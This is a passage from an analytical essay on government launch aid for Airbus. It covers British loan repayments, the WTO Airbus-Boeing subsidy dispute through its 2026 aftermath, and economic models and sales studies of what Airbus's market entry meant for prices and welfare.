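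Any real return Britain made on the A320 must therefore have come later, and it probably did. An MP said in Hansard (2001) that the company had repaid the launch aid "with interest by December 1999", and the minister confirmed that money was still coming in. Hayward goes much further, writing that the A320, with more than 11,300 sales, would repay all the public money Britain had put into civil aircraft since 1945. The receipts up to 1999 are far below that total, as Concorde alone had cost British taxpayers about £880 million. His claim could still be true if the levy applied to most of the aircraft Airbus sold afterwards, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

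Even on a cautious reading, the A320 loan worked out far better than Concorde. The Treasury had opposed the loan, and nobody in 1982 could have known that the A320 would become one of the best-selling airliners in history.

### Why the totals for the 1990s do not give a return

In February 2001 Alan Johnson, the minister responsible for launch aid, gave Parliament figures for all civil aerospace, including engines. Over the ten financial years to March 2000, the government awarded £999 million and received £915 million. The two figures mostly concern different loans, so they do not show that taxpayers got back about 92% of what they lent. Much of the £915 million repaid loans from the 1970s and 1980s, while most of the loans awarded in the 1990s had barely begun to earn anything.

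According to Aviation Strategy's figures, by 1998/99 the government had lent £447.1 million for the A330 and A340 and received £7.3 million, although airlines had been flying the A340 since 1993. Slow repayment doesn't mean the loan was a bad one. The government had also lent £261.8 million for one version of Rolls-Royce's RB211 engine and received £123 million. It had lent more than it had received for every programme listed except the A320.

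Calculating a rate of return requires the date and amount of each payment on each loan. In the example above, the aircraft that arrived three years late brought in the same 157 as those that arrived on time, but the return fell from 5% to 3.7%. Totals also don't show the effect of inflation or whether one very successful aircraft made up for several poor ones. The £915 million is well above the £588.2 million in levies that Aviation Strategy lists for all the programmes together, so it presumably includes older programmes missing from that list.

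Johnson told MPs that the government expected "a substantial real rate of return" on every launch investment of the previous ten years. He refused to give details of any of them because they were commercially confidential.

The rest of the exchange suggests what MPs wanted from the loans. One asked about jobs in Burnley. Johnson replied that the industry had added an average of £2 billion to the balance of trade over 21 years, and that the A380 would create 22,000 jobs and safeguard 62,000 more. The contracts provided only for payments of money, but the politicians who defended them in public mostly talked about jobs, perhaps partly because jobs were easier to explain than a discounted levy.

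By some standards, the interest rates were not generous. Aviation Strategy reports that the British government usually charged 6 to 8 percentage points above inflation. At 7%, the levy in the example would rise from 0.79 to about 0.93 per aircraft. By late 1999 British Aerospace was asking for a lower rate on the A380, and people inside the company questioned whether launch aid was worth having. One political argument for applying was that the loan would show Britain's commitment to European projects.

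### French and German contracts

The evidence on French and German loans is thinner. Gellman Research Associates estimated the totals up to 1990, but its figures mixed launch aid with production subsidies and new capital. The WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* (2019), a report from the trade dispute over Airbus, describes contracts from all four lending countries based on the documents themselves, but the published version replaces most of the amounts, dates and key terms with asterisks.

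Some differences between the governments' loans are known. Germany's state development bank, KfW, lent Airbus money for the A350, a long-haul jet that entered service in 2015. Airbus drew the loan in tranches, repaid the principal as it delivered aircraft, and later renegotiated the terms. France agreed to lend for both the A380 and the A350, but Airbus chose not to draw the full amount of either loan. It also left part of the British A350 loan undrawn. In 2018 Airbus paid off the balance of the British loan, with interest, while the French, German and Spanish contracts continued.

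An earlier panel in the same dispute had read all the contracts that the United States was challenging at the time. *Panel Report Answers to the WTO Dispute's Key Questions About Airbus Subsidies* (2010) quotes the panel as finding that every one was an unsecured loan at a below-market rate, with repayments that came late and depended on sales. The four countries therefore seem to have used broadly the same design. With the rates removed, the documents don't show whether France or Germany demanded as high a real return as Britain did, or whether either received it.

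Confidentiality affects the British evidence too. In 1997 a minister gave the exact sums lent and repaid for the A320, which was doing well. In November 2000 another minister refused to say what return the government expected on the A380 or how much Airbus would owe. Governments may have good commercial reasons for keeping a contract confidential while a project is under way. But if they publish the results of past successes more readily than the terms of loans still at risk, the public record will make launch aid look better than it is.

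### The A380

Lenders including Germany, France and Britain provided about €3.5 billion in loans for the A380 in 2000, according to a report in the trade journal AJOT. Sales were disappointingly slow, and by January 2018 Airbus executives were warning that they might end the programme unless the airline Emirates, its largest customer, ordered more.

Emirates placed the order, and in February 2018 Airbus announced that the governments had agreed to ease the repayments. Its accounts showed that expected future payments on all government advances had fallen by about 17%, to €5.9 billion, a saving of more than $1.4 billion. This saving doesn't measure what the governments conceded, because it covered more than the A380 and came partly from Airbus expecting to sell fewer A380s and so owe less in levies. A person familiar with the deal told reporters that the lenders had not reduced the outstanding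 capital.

The European Union and the United States later gave the WTO opposite accounts of why the governments agreed to the new terms. The EU argued that the terms helped the governments as lenders. Airbus's repayments to them depended on deliveries, so they would lose heavily if it stopped production, and easier terms might let them "salvage their investments". The United States argued that Airbus had moved the rising cost of an unsuccessful aircraft onto taxpayers.

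These accounts are more compatible than either side admitted. A lender who is repaid only through deliveries has good reason to accept less per aircraft if that keeps the factory open. The borrower knows this and can ask for better terms when sales are poor. The design of the loan therefore creates a soft budget constraint. Benn faced a similar choice over Concorde in 1974, when stopping would also have cost money, but he was spending a grant he never expected to recover.

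Jobs may also have played a part. In the same month, as Britain prepared to leave the EU, Airbus's chief executive, Tom Enders, wrote to the British government. He promised that Airbus would stay in Britain "long into the future" and mentioned the thousands of people who worked on the A380 at its British sites. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one.

Despite the new terms, Airbus announced on 14 February 2019, a year after the deal, that it would end the A380 programme and complete the last deliveries by 2021. The governments therefore lost the levies they had expected from later sales. The exact loss is unclear, because Airbus called the revised contracts confidential and gave few details. Johnson's promise of a substantial real return had covered the A380 loan too, since the government had signed that contract by November 2000.

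### Would a private lender have offered the same terms?

A government can get all its money back, with interest, and still have given a subsidy. This point was central to the Airbus trade dispute, which began at the World Trade Organization in 2004.

The United States and the European Community, the EU's forerunner, had tried to settle the matter in 1992. By Airbus's account, they agreed that European governments could lend up to 33% of an aircraft's development cost, and that Boeing could receive grants worth up to 3% of the American civil aviation industry's turnover. In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a WTO complaint about launch aid and other support going back almost forty years. The EU filed a complaint about Boeing the same day.

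The United States presented launch aid as an industrial strategy. The US Trade Representative's *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States of America* (2006) argued that the four lending governments had set out to create the world's largest producer of airliners and had succeeded, taking Airbus from nothing to first place in less than four decades.

In *The WTO EC* (2011), Simon Lester, a former WTO legal officer, sets out the legal test for challenging a subsidy. A subsidy is a financial contribution from a government that benefits the recipient, meaning that its terms are better than the market would offer. The complaining country must also show that the subsidy was specific to certain firms or industries and did serious harm, such as lost sales.

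In the example, the government asked for a 5% return. A private investor facing the same risk of poor sales might have wanted 10%. At that rate, ten years of levies totalling 157 are worth 66 at the start. The manufacturer received 100, so the benefit is 34, even if every aircraft sells and the government earns the 5% it asked for. To earn 10%, the government would have needed a levy of about 1.19 per aircraft.

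The rulings depend on the rate a private investor would have charged, but no such investor existed. The WTO's judges estimated it by adding a premium for the risk of the particular aircraft to the company's general borrowing rate. The parties disputed both figures. The premium is especially hard to estimate because very few private lenders have ever financed a new airliner on terms that depended on its sales. The difference in risk also explains how people at British Aerospace could find launch aid expensive while the panel found it cheap. A company compares the rate with that of its ordinary loans, which it has to repay whatever happens, but a government that provides launch aid might never be repaid.

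### What the WTO decided about Airbus

The panel published its ruling of more than a thousand pages in June 2010. *US claims "landmark" victory in WTO Airbus dispute* (Raja, 2010) reported that the launch aid came to more than €15 billion. The panel called launch aid a "risk transferring device" that changed the economics of launching a new aircraft. It found that the loans had helped Airbus to launch each of its models and had cost Boeing sales in Europe and elsewhere.

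The panel also ruled that the German, Spanish and British loans for the A380 were export subsidies, which WTO rules prohibit outright, because the governments had granted them in expectation of exports. This reasoning came close to making the lenders' commercial expectations illegal, since a government whose loan is repaid from worldwide sales of an airliner can hardly avoid expecting exports. In 2011 the Appellate Body, which heard WTO appeals, rejected it. The Appellate Body asked instead whether the loans gave the company an incentive to favour exports over domestic sales, but it had too little evidence to decide. It upheld most of the panel's findings about harm to Boeing.

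As Lester points out, the judges never found launch aid illegal in itself. A government could keep making loans repaid from sales if it charged a market rate. The Appellate Body also refused to consider launch aid as a continuing programme, so the United States had to challenge each loan separately.

A second dispute followed over whether the EU had complied. In 2018 the Appellate Body decided that the EU no longer had to act on the loans for the A300, A310, A320, A330 and A340, because their subsidy effects had ended before the December 2011 compliance deadline. It found that the loans for the A380 and A350 were still harming Boeing.

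The EU listed the 2018 A380 deal among its steps to comply, along with the new German A350 terms and the early repayment in Britain. The United States replied that the new terms had made the subsidies larger, and that repaying a cheap loan on its cheap terms did not undo the subsidy. The panel said the EU had given no evidence that the governments took these steps in order to comply. The steps look more like ordinary loan management that lawyers later presented as compliance.

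By Airbus's account, the panel found in its December 2019 report that the A380 loans no longer reduced Boeing's sales, because Airbus had stopped selling the aircraft. It also found that the new A350 terms were still too generous. The EU appealed, but the United States was blocking the appointment of WTO appeal judges, so nobody could hear the case. In October 2019, the WTO had already authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The United States imposed 10% on aircraft and 25% on other products. Euronews (2026) lists wine, spirits, cheese and tobacco among the goods that the two sides taxed, so producers who had nothing to do with the aircraft loans bore some of their cost.

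Airbus's replies to the rulings have some merit. The United States had accepted launch aid within limits in 1992, and the rulings on the older loans came too late to change much. But Airbus overstates its case in places, such as when it says that the WTO found all European research programmes fully compatible with the rules. According to the 2019 report, the first panel found that most of the research grants in dispute were specific subsidies. The Appellate Body overturned only the finding that the grants had harmed Boeing, because the panel had not linked them to the launch of particular aircraft.

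Part of the dispute was about how much sooner launch aid had let Airbus begin work on its aircraft. The EU argued that the aid had only "limited accelerating effects" on the A380 and A350, so after enough years it could no longer be the reason the aircraft existed. The United States said that this contradicted earlier findings. Neither side claimed that governments had pushed Airbus to build or test an aircraft faster.

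### Boeing's subsidies

The parallel case went against the United States. According to Airbus, which had an obvious interest in the result, a WTO panel found in 2011 that Boeing had received at least $5.3 billion in illegal subsidies, much of it through research for NASA. It also found that Boeing could not have launched the 787 with all its technologies without public research money. The Appellate Body largely upheld the decision in 2012. In October 2020, after further rulings on tax breaks, the WTO authorised the EU to tax $4 billion of American goods a year.

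The WTO based the two awards on the harm each side's subsidies did to the other, so they do not show that Airbus received nearly twice as much help. A small subsidy that decides whether a company launches an aircraft can do more harm than a large one that adds to its profits.

Repayment terms also differed. A European lender that received a levy on each aircraft had at least some chance of getting its money back, but Boeing didn't have to repay its research money or tax breaks from sales. In 2013, after Boeing threatened to build elsewhere, Washington State offered tax breaks worth $8.7 billion for the 777X, a new long-haul jet, to keep factories in the state. Its governor, Jay Inslee, complained that companies in this position "put a gun to your ribs" and threaten to take 20,000 jobs away.

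### From the 2020 contracts to the 2021 truce

In July 2020 Airbus agreed to change its French and Spanish A350 loans to match what the WTO considered the right interest rate and allowance for risk. Airbus presented this as its last concession in the dispute.

If the new rates were higher, as the earlier rulings imply, France and Spain stood to earn more on the loans than they had originally asked for. The pressure to raise the rates came from the US government and from tariffs on European exports, not from the lenders' own finance ministries. Commercial expectations can therefore come from outside a project, as they did here when a rival's government objected and governments that might have accepted a poor return in exchange for jobs had to ask for a market return.

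The two sides agreed a truce in June 2021 and suspended the tariffs for five years (USTR, 2021). Each said that it intended to finance its manufacturer only on market terms. They would also fund research through an open process, avoid support that harmed the other side, and cooperate against unfair practices by countries with state-led economies, with China as the main concern. They did not agree on how to calculate a market rate, which they had disputed for almost seventeen years, and left that to a working group.

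Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, wanted to keep the tariffs available. Air Freight News quoted her as saying that being able to bring them back would help to "keep each other honest". Some trade experts thought the United States had given up too much leverage by suspending them.

### After the five years ended

The suspension ran until 10 July 2026. A month earlier, the two governments were still talking and had announced no extension. On 6 July the EU acted on its own through the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026), which suspended the European tariffs again from 11 July, this time with no end date. The Commission said that the United States had not brought back its tariffs and that little else had changed, but it promised to keep the decision under review. In *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, a notice to grain traders, Gafta reminded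 its members that the list of American goods included wheat and beet pulp.

Washington had not formally extended the truce by late July, according to *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*, a Reuters story in Air Freight News, but four people familiar with the matter said both sides had in effect set the dispute aside for now. On 9 July the Trump administration opened 180 days of negotiations over aircraft imports, according to *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs* (Corry, 2026). Those talks concern possible new American tariffs and are separate from the old WTO case.

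A new loan soon strained the truce. On 29 June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced up to €3 billion for Airbus, its largest corporate loan ever. EIB (2026) says the first €1 billion is for research and development in civil and military aviation, and presents the package as support for Europe's technological leadership and economic security. Boeing asked the US government to demand the full terms. It pointed out that the money would support Airbus's investments through 2030, when Airbus planned to start developing a successor to the latest version of the A320.

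Jamieson Greer, who now held Tai's post, complained about the loan in July and again on 26 October, when he said his office had still received no details and that the loan might break the truce. An EU spokesperson replied the next day that the loan was fully in line with the 2021 deal and was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program" (Naharnet, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026). By then neither side had brought back its tariffs. Marc Busch, a trade expert at Georgetown University, said Europe would not back down over a company as important as Airbus (Rogelberg, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, 2026).

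The EU has a reasonable legal argument. In the first WTO case, loans from the European Investment Bank were the only kind of support the panel did not find to be specific subsidies, and the bank says it lends to thousands of companies. It also calls the Airbus loan a normal one that carries interest. If Airbus has to repay the loan regardless of how many aircraft it sells, the loan isn't launch aid in the usual sense. But the truce also requires market terms, and a loan with fixed repayments can still be too cheap. Checking that would require the interest rate, the security and the repayment dates, which Greer said he had not been given. The American talks on aircraft imports are due to end in early January 2027.

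## Economic models and sales statistics on Airbus's entry

The WTO's judges had to decide whether European loans had harmed Boeing. Economists have asked more broadly who gained and who lost from Airbus's entry, counting airlines and taxpayers as well as the two manufacturers. Some have used models to estimate what the market would have been like without Airbus, while others have looked for the effects of its entry in records of prices and deliveries.

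### How a subsidy can move profits between countries

In papers from 1983 and 1985, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer argued that a government can sometimes make its country richer by subsidising an exporter. A subsidy normally costs taxpayers more than the country gains. But when an industry has only a few firms, each can charge well above its costs, and a subsidy can shift some of a foreign firm's profit to the home firm.

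Suppose two firms in different countries sell the same product to a third country. The margin on each unit is 12 minus the number of units the two firms make in total. Each firm chooses its own output, taking the other's as given. Each makes 4 units, which leaves a margin of 4 and gives each firm a profit of 16. If one government then pays its firm 3 per unit, that firm expands to 6 units, and its rival cuts back to 3 because the price has fallen. The margin before the subsidy is now 3, so the subsidised firm earns 36, of which 18 came from taxpayers. Net of the subsidy, its country earns 18 instead of 16, and the rival's profit falls from 16 to 9.

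The subsidy makes the firm's larger output believable. Without it, the rival would have had no reason to believe an announcement that the firm would make 6 units, because with the rival still making 4, the firm would earn more by making 4 as well.

The gain disappears if the other government responds with the same subsidy. When both pay 3 per unit, each firm makes 5 units, the margin falls to 2, each country ends up with 10, and only the customers benefit.

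### A market with room for one

Some aircraft markets may support only one manufacturer. Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a game in which Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to build a new aircraft. If both build, each loses $5 million, but if only one builds, it earns $100 million. The table gives the profits in millions of dollars, with Boeing's first.

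| | Both build | Only Boeing builds | Only Airbus builds | Result | Europe's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | −5, −5 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | Whoever commits first builds alone | 0 if Boeing is first |
| Europe pays Airbus 25 | −5, 20 | 100, 0 | 0, 125 | Only Airbus builds | 100 |
| Europe pays Airbus 25 and Boeing has lower costs | 5, 20 | 125, 0 | 0, 125 | Both build | −5 |

Without a subsidy, neither firm wants to build if it expects the other to. With a subsidy of 25 from Europe, Airbus makes money whatever Boeing does, so it builds. Boeing sees this and withdraws rather than lose 5. Airbus earns 125, and Europe is 100 better off after the subsidy is subtracted.

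In the last row, Boeing's costs are slightly lower, so it would earn 5 even against Airbus and therefore stays. Airbus collects 20, all of it from the taxpayer, and Europe loses 5. Boeing needs only enough of an advantage to turn its loss of 5 into a profit for the result to reverse. A larger subsidy would not help Europe either, because Airbus will build for any payment above 5, and anything beyond that only moves money from taxpayers to the company.

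Airbus's first aircraft seems closer to the case in the last row. The A300 had its part of the market almost to itself until 1982, when Boeing delivered the first 767. European support had not kept Boeing out, so any gain to Europe had to come from cheaper aircraft for its airlines. The textbook example excludes this gain by assuming that all customers are in other countries.

Boeing did stay out of the A380's market, updating its 747 instead of building a double-decker. The textbook, written when Airbus had delivered 101 A380s, therefore suggested that the profits might cover the subsidies. Airbus had said that it needed to sell 250 to recover its development costs, and it expected to sell 1,500 over twenty years. It delivered 251, but by then development had cost far more than planned. Keeping Boeing out was worth little because the market was too small for even one manufacturer.

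### How the simulations work

The numbers in a payoff table are invented, so economists use calibrated simulations to get more realistic ones. They write equations for what airlines will pay, what each aircraft costs to build and how firms choose their output. They take some of the numbers from the industry, guess others, and adjust the rest until the equations reproduce sales and prices they know or expect. Then they remove Airbus and solve the equations again. Economists can observe only the market with Airbus, and a model that fits that market can still be wrong about the one without it.

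The best-known simulation, in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988), covers the A300 and the 767. *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry* (Klepper, 1994) builds on Klepper's 1990 paper and covers the manufacturers' main product ranges.

Both models depend heavily on how costs fall as a firm gains experience. They assume that when a firm's total output rises by 1%, the cost of building the next aircraft falls by 0.2%, so each doubling of output cuts the cost by about 13%. (Klepper's text gives 20% per doubling, but the costs in his results fit the lower figure.) A firm that builds 400 aircraft makes the last one for about 30% of the cost of the first. If two firms build 200 each, their last aircraft cost about 35% as much as their first. Splitting the market therefore makes the final aircraft about 15% more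 expensive to build, and both firms have to pay to develop a design. A second manufacturer adds these costs even if it is just as good as the first, but it also lowers the prices airlines pay.

### Three estimates of a world without Airbus

Baldwin and Krugman treated the A300 and the 767 as the same product. They assumed that each cost $1.5 billion to develop and that, if the price rose by 1%, airlines would buy 2% fewer. To allow for the A300's slow start, they had Airbus pay for development in 1974 but sell nothing until 1979. They adjusted the model to match 1984, when the two firms sold 48 aircraft at about $50 million each and Airbus had 39.6% of sales. The model matched these figures only if Airbus's production costs were 17.2% higher than Boeing's at the same output.

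In this model, Airbus sells 398 aircraft by 1998 and loses $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, with interest at 5%. This loss is large but far below the $10 billion to $12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested. The sales forecast was fairly good. Airbus sold 481 A300s between 1974 and 1998. It had delivered 57 of them before 1979, which leaves 424 for the period in the model.

Without Airbus, Boeing would have charged between a third and two fifths more for the 767 and made a profit of $6.3 billion on it instead of $1.0 billion. European airlines and their passengers gained about $1.4 billion from the lower prices, so Europe roughly broke even. The United States lost about $3 billion, because Boeing lost more than American customers gained. The rest of the world paid nothing and gained $1.8 billion.

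These results assume that airlines which bought an A300 between 1979 and 1981 would otherwise have waited for the 767. Baldwin and Krugman also tried a version in which those sales would have been lost without the A300. In that version, Europe gained about $1 billion from Airbus, and the world gained several billion dollars instead of losing about $1.2 billion. They thought waiting was more realistic, since it seems unlikely that having such an aircraft three years earlier was worth so much. They are probably right, but whether the world gained or lost depends on this assumption.

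Klepper instead assumed that Airbus and Boeing were equally efficient, and that Airbus's costs were higher because it had built fewer aircraft. By 1987 Boeing had made 1,070 of the narrow-body types in his model, while Airbus had made none. With the manufacturers' forecasts up to 2006, the model gives Airbus 31% of narrow-body sales, 53% of medium-range wide-bodies and 45% of long-range aircraft. Airbus still loses $2.8 billion over the period, or about 1% of its revenue, while Boeing earns $45 billion.

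The difference matters to a sponsor because governments might have had to support a less efficient Airbus forever, while an Airbus that only lacked experience could catch up. Airbus now outsells Boeing, which fits Klepper's explanation better, although other things have changed since. His sales forecast was much too low, at least in the long run. He expected Airbus to sell about 1,100 narrow-bodies by 2006, and the A320 has now sold more than 11,300.

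Damien Neven and Paul Seabright reached a more favourable result for Airbus in *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case* (1995). They estimated that Airbus would earn a return of 6–11% and reduce Boeing's profits by at least $100 billion, leaving Europe better off but the world as a whole worse off. Even this return may not have satisfied a private investor, because the 8.7% that Gellman Research Associates used as the cost of commercial borrowing is near the middle of the range.

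The table compares the three simulations. Baldwin and Krugman's amounts are in 1974 dollars and Klepper's in 1986 dollars.

| Study | Aircraft | Assumed market without Airbus | Effect on prices and Boeing | Effect on Europe | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and Krugman | A300 and 767 | Boeing alone, and airlines wait for the 767 | Prices down by over a quarter; Boeing loses $5.3 billion | About even | Loss of $1.2 billion |
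| Baldwin and Krugman | A300 and 767 | Boeing alone, and airlines do not wait | Prices down by over a quarter; Boeing loses $3.2 billion | Gain of $1.0 billion | Gain of several billion |
| Klepper | Three classes of airliner | Boeing alone | Prices down by 3–14%; Boeing loses $107.6 billion | Gain of $7.7 billion | Loss of $73.6 billion |
| Klepper | Three classes of airliner | Two established American firms | Prices slightly up; American firms gain $12.0 billion | Loss of $3.7 billion | Gain of $5.9 billion |
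| Neven and Seabright | Large airliners | No Airbus | Boeing loses at least $100 billion | Gain | Loss |

Most of Klepper's $73.6 billion loss to the world is monopoly profit that Boeing would otherwise have earned, and a European government has little reason to count that as a cost. But his $7.7 billion gain for Europe doesn't mean that taxpayers did well. If governments paid the $20 billion in subsidies that some people projected, Europeans would lose about $10 billion as taxpayers and customers combined, while Airbus would gain.

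### Support for the launch and support for each sale

Klepper distinguished between money for developing an aircraft and a payment for each aircraft. Development money gets a firm into the market, but once there, the firm has no reason to build more aircraft than it otherwise would. A payment for each aircraft makes every extra sale more profitable, so the firm cuts its price and expands. The levy on launch aid makes every extra sale less profitable, so the firm raises its price and sells fewer aircraft.

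Launch support could still affect a rival's behaviour. An established manufacturer might try to bankrupt a newcomer by selling at a loss for a few years. That makes no sense if governments will keep paying the newcomer's bills, and Klepper thought Europe's commitment to Airbus was credible enough to rule it out. The soft budget constraint that made Concorde so expensive was therefore useful to Airbus. But the support was hard to limit, because Airbus needed a full range of aircraft to compete. Governments had agreed in the 1960s to support one aircraft and ended up paying for several.

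Klepper then tested a subsidy for each Airbus aircraft sold in the two classes where Boeing had more experience. A subsidy of 20% of the price raised Airbus's share of narrow-body sales from 31% to 60%. Total sales of all aircraft rose by less than 7%, so Airbus mostly took sales from Boeing, along with the experience that lowers costs. With a subsidy above 22%, the model had no solution with both firms in the market.

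Such subsidies look attractive for Europe only if the United States does not respond. In one of Klepper's examples, Europe spends $14 billion on them. The United States can then restore Boeing's output with a subsidy of only 3%, costing about $4 billion, because Boeing starts with lower costs. Airbus gains $10 billion in profit, so Europe is $4 billion worse off. If European governments expected this response, they would do better not to subsidize Airbus in this way.

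### Weak points in the models

Klepper's results depend on how strongly airlines respond to prices. Based on studies of air travel, he thought a 1% rise in aircraft prices would probably reduce purchases by less than 1%. But his model had no solution at that level, so he used a response of more than 2% for two of the three classes. This makes a Boeing monopoly look better than it should, because a monopolist can't raise prices much when customers respond strongly to them. It also helps explain why removing Airbus from the model increases prices by only 3–16%.

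In a comment on Klepper's paper, the economist Heather Hazard pointed out another problem. In his account, manufacturers charge high prices when demand exceeds their capacity, but in 1989 the big three had orders worth about $133 billion and their margins were still thin. Hazard also thought that models should allow for other things governments want, including national prestige, security, and skills that spread to other industries. The simulations leave these out, so a sponsor can't use them to judge whether Airbus was worth having for reasons other than money.

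Economists have since modelled subsidies on a larger scale. *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors* (Rotunno, Ruta and Verma, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates the size of industrial subsidies across countries and puts them into a model with many sectors and falling unit costs. Unlike the Airbus simulations, this kind of model can trace a subsidy's effects through several economies.

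### What happened to prices

Simulations need assumptions about demand, but economists can also estimate demand from sales. In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) did this using worldwide prices and sales of wide-body aircraft from 1969 to 1998. They treated each aircraft type as a set of features, such as seats, range and weight, and assumed that each airline picks the type that best suits its needs for the price.

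The main difficulty is that better aircraft usually cost more, so airlines can appear not to mind high prices. To get around this, Irwin and Pavcnik used price differences linked to factors other than an aircraft's own quality, such as factory wages, the price of aluminium and the features of competing aircraft. This made the estimated effect of price about six times as large. On average, an aircraft whose price rose by 1% lost 2% of its market share.

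The study also estimated that in the early 1970s, about 89% of the average wide-body's price was the manufacturer's margin over the cost of building one more aircraft. By the late 1990s that share had fallen to 45%, even though Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had left the market. Competition from Airbus is a plausible reason, but the study did not estimate what margins would have been without Airbus.

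The margins do not cover development costs. The early ones are also probably too high, because the method ignores how expensive a new factory's first aircraft are to make, so the fall in margins is better evidence than their level. Irwin and Pavcnik put the margin on Lockheed's L-1011 at 50–60%, but the economist Lanier Benkard, who had detailed data on the labour that went into that aircraft, found a margin of about zero or less.

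Irwin and Pavcnik also tested whether prices rose after the United States and Europe agreed to limit aircraft subsidies in 1992. They compared prices from 1985 until the agreement with prices after it, adjusting for economic growth, oil prices, the number and size of competitors, and any steady trend. In the published version, *Airbus versus Boeing revisited*, the increase was 9.4% with few of these adjustments and 3.7% with all of them. Prices rose by about the same percentage for Airbus and Boeing.

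This is what we would expect if subsidies had been holding prices down. When Airbus has to charge more, Boeing can charge more too. But anything else that raised all aircraft prices after 1992 would have produced the same pattern, and there were no manufacturers outside the agreement to use as a comparison. Irwin and Pavcnik accept that they can't isolate the agreement's effect.

They calculated that the price rise was consistent with an increase of about 5% in the cost of building each aircraft. The 2001 draft gave 7.5%, despite a slightly smaller price rise, so the cost figure is quite sensitive to the method. Neither version used data on the subsidies themselves. Macmillan's textbook nevertheless gives 7.5–12.5% of production costs as an estimate of how much the agreement cut subsidies, the same range inferred from prices in the draft.

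Six years before the A380 entered service, the 2001 draft also forecast that Airbus would sell 17 or 18 a year at a 20% discount from the list price, and that more of the lost sales would come from Airbus's own long-range aircraft than from the 747. Airbus delivered 251 between 2007 and 2021, or about 17 a year. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation used the 1998 market and airlines later had newer aircraft to choose from. But it was much closer than Airbus's own forecast of 1,500 in twenty years, or 75 a year. The governments that lent money for the A380 would have been wise to ask for an independent estimate of this kind.

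### Did governments make the sales?

Boeing complained that European governments pressed airlines to buy Airbus. Jopp and Spoerer (2020), in *How Political Were Airbus and Boeing Sales in the 1970s and 1980s?*, tested this using all 2,215 wide-body aircraft delivered between 1969 and 1989, which went to 145 customers in 77 countries. They called a sale political if governments deliberately intervened to bring it about. They could not observe intervention directly without access to company files, so they looked at whether the state owned the airline, and at the colonial history, trade and foreign aid of the airline's country.

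A simple count gives Boeing's complaint some support. From 1974 to 1989, state-owned airlines' share of deliveries was 11 percentage points higher for Airbus than for Boeing. But American airlines were private and mostly bought American aircraft, so the gap could reflect geography as much as politics.

Jopp and Spoerer therefore ran regressions on about 100 airlines outside the United States and the Airbus countries to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant. In the 1980s, full state ownership raised an airline's chance of buying any Airbus wide-body by about 34 percentage points. They found no such effect in the 1970s, when Airbus most needed customers.

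Colonial history had the opposite of the expected effect. In the 1980s, airlines from former French colonies were about 33 percentage points less likely to buy from Airbus, and those from former British colonies about 18 points less likely. If France used its influence in its former colonies to sell aircraft, it had little success. The evidence on whether aid affected sales was weak.

The result for state ownership fits Boeing's complaint but doesn't prove pressure. State airlines may have differed from private ones in their routes or finances, which the regressions left out. About 100 airlines is also a small sample for some twenty explanatory factors, and the regressions treated an airline that bought one Airbus the same as one that bought thirty.

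Jopp and Spoerer also made a rough count of suspect sales, which came to between two and eleven aircraft a year for each manufacturer. After 1980, suspect sales made up somewhere between 10% and 30% of Airbus's wide-body deliveries. Boeing had almost none after 1984. Neither manufacturer's suspect sales exceeded 11% of all wide-body deliveries in any year.

They present this count as a lower bound, but it could be too high. It includes every wide-body that Airbus delivered to Air France, Lufthansa and the Spanish airline Iberia, though those airlines may have wanted some of them anyway. It also counts sales to state airlines in former French colonies, on the grounds that such airlines usually avoided Airbus and so must have had a political reason to buy. Even by their highest estimate, most Airbus deliveries in the 1980s were not suspect.

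### Would Boeing have had the market to itself?

Both the simulations and the sales data indicate that competition held prices down, and that governments could affect the prices both firms charged by changing their support for one. Whether Airbus's entry was good for Europe or the world is much less certain, because that depends on who else would have been selling aircraft without Airbus.

In Klepper's model, Europe gains $7.7 billion from Airbus's entry if the alternative was a Boeing monopoly and loses $3.7 billion if it was two established American firms. Baldwin and Krugman thought that without Airbus, Boeing would have had practically no competition in wide-bodies. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had both lost a lot of money selling similar aircraft in a market too small for two. By 1984 McDonnell Douglas had stopped making its DC-10, and it restarted small-scale production only because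 it could also sell a military version.

But these firms competed with Airbus, among others, so their failure doesn't show how they would have done without it. Jopp and Spoerer infer from airlines' buying patterns that Boeing did as much as Airbus to push Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas aside, probably through the 767. If they are right, a Boeing monopoly was a real possibility without Airbus, though Lockheed or McDonnell Douglas might have lasted longer with one fewer competitor.

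A monopoly would also have been less efficient than Klepper's model implies if firms stop learning early. His model lets costs fall throughout production, so one large manufacturer always has an advantage over two smaller ones. Benkard found that Lockheed had learned almost all it could after about 80 L-1011s. Two manufacturers that each build several hundred aircraft would then have similar costs, and airlines would get lower prices without much waste. However, this evidence comes from one unsuccessful aircraft. In Benkard's simulations, capping a manufacturer's market share also hurt consumers, so he did not conclude that more equal competition is always better.

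### Cheaper aircraft and earlier aircraft

A rival can force a manufacturer to lower its prices or to finish its next aircraft sooner. These studies cover the effect on prices much more fully than the effect on timing. Baldwin and Krugman took the date when each aircraft entered service from history or company plans, as did Klepper, so no firm in their models could finish an aircraft sooner by spending more or testing less. The statistical studies cover aircraft already on sale, and none of their sales data go beyond 1998, long before Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX.

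Baldwin and Krugman's model gives some idea of what it was worth to arrive early, and implies that being first is worth much less when customers can wait. Airbus had three years, from 1979 to 1981, before Boeing began delivering the 767. If airlines had needed to buy at once, the model implies that Airbus could have charged nearly $100 million for each aircraft. But airlines knew that a rival was coming and that prices would then fall to about $50 million. Many would have waited, so Airbus could charge only about $61 million in 1979 and $55 million in 1981.

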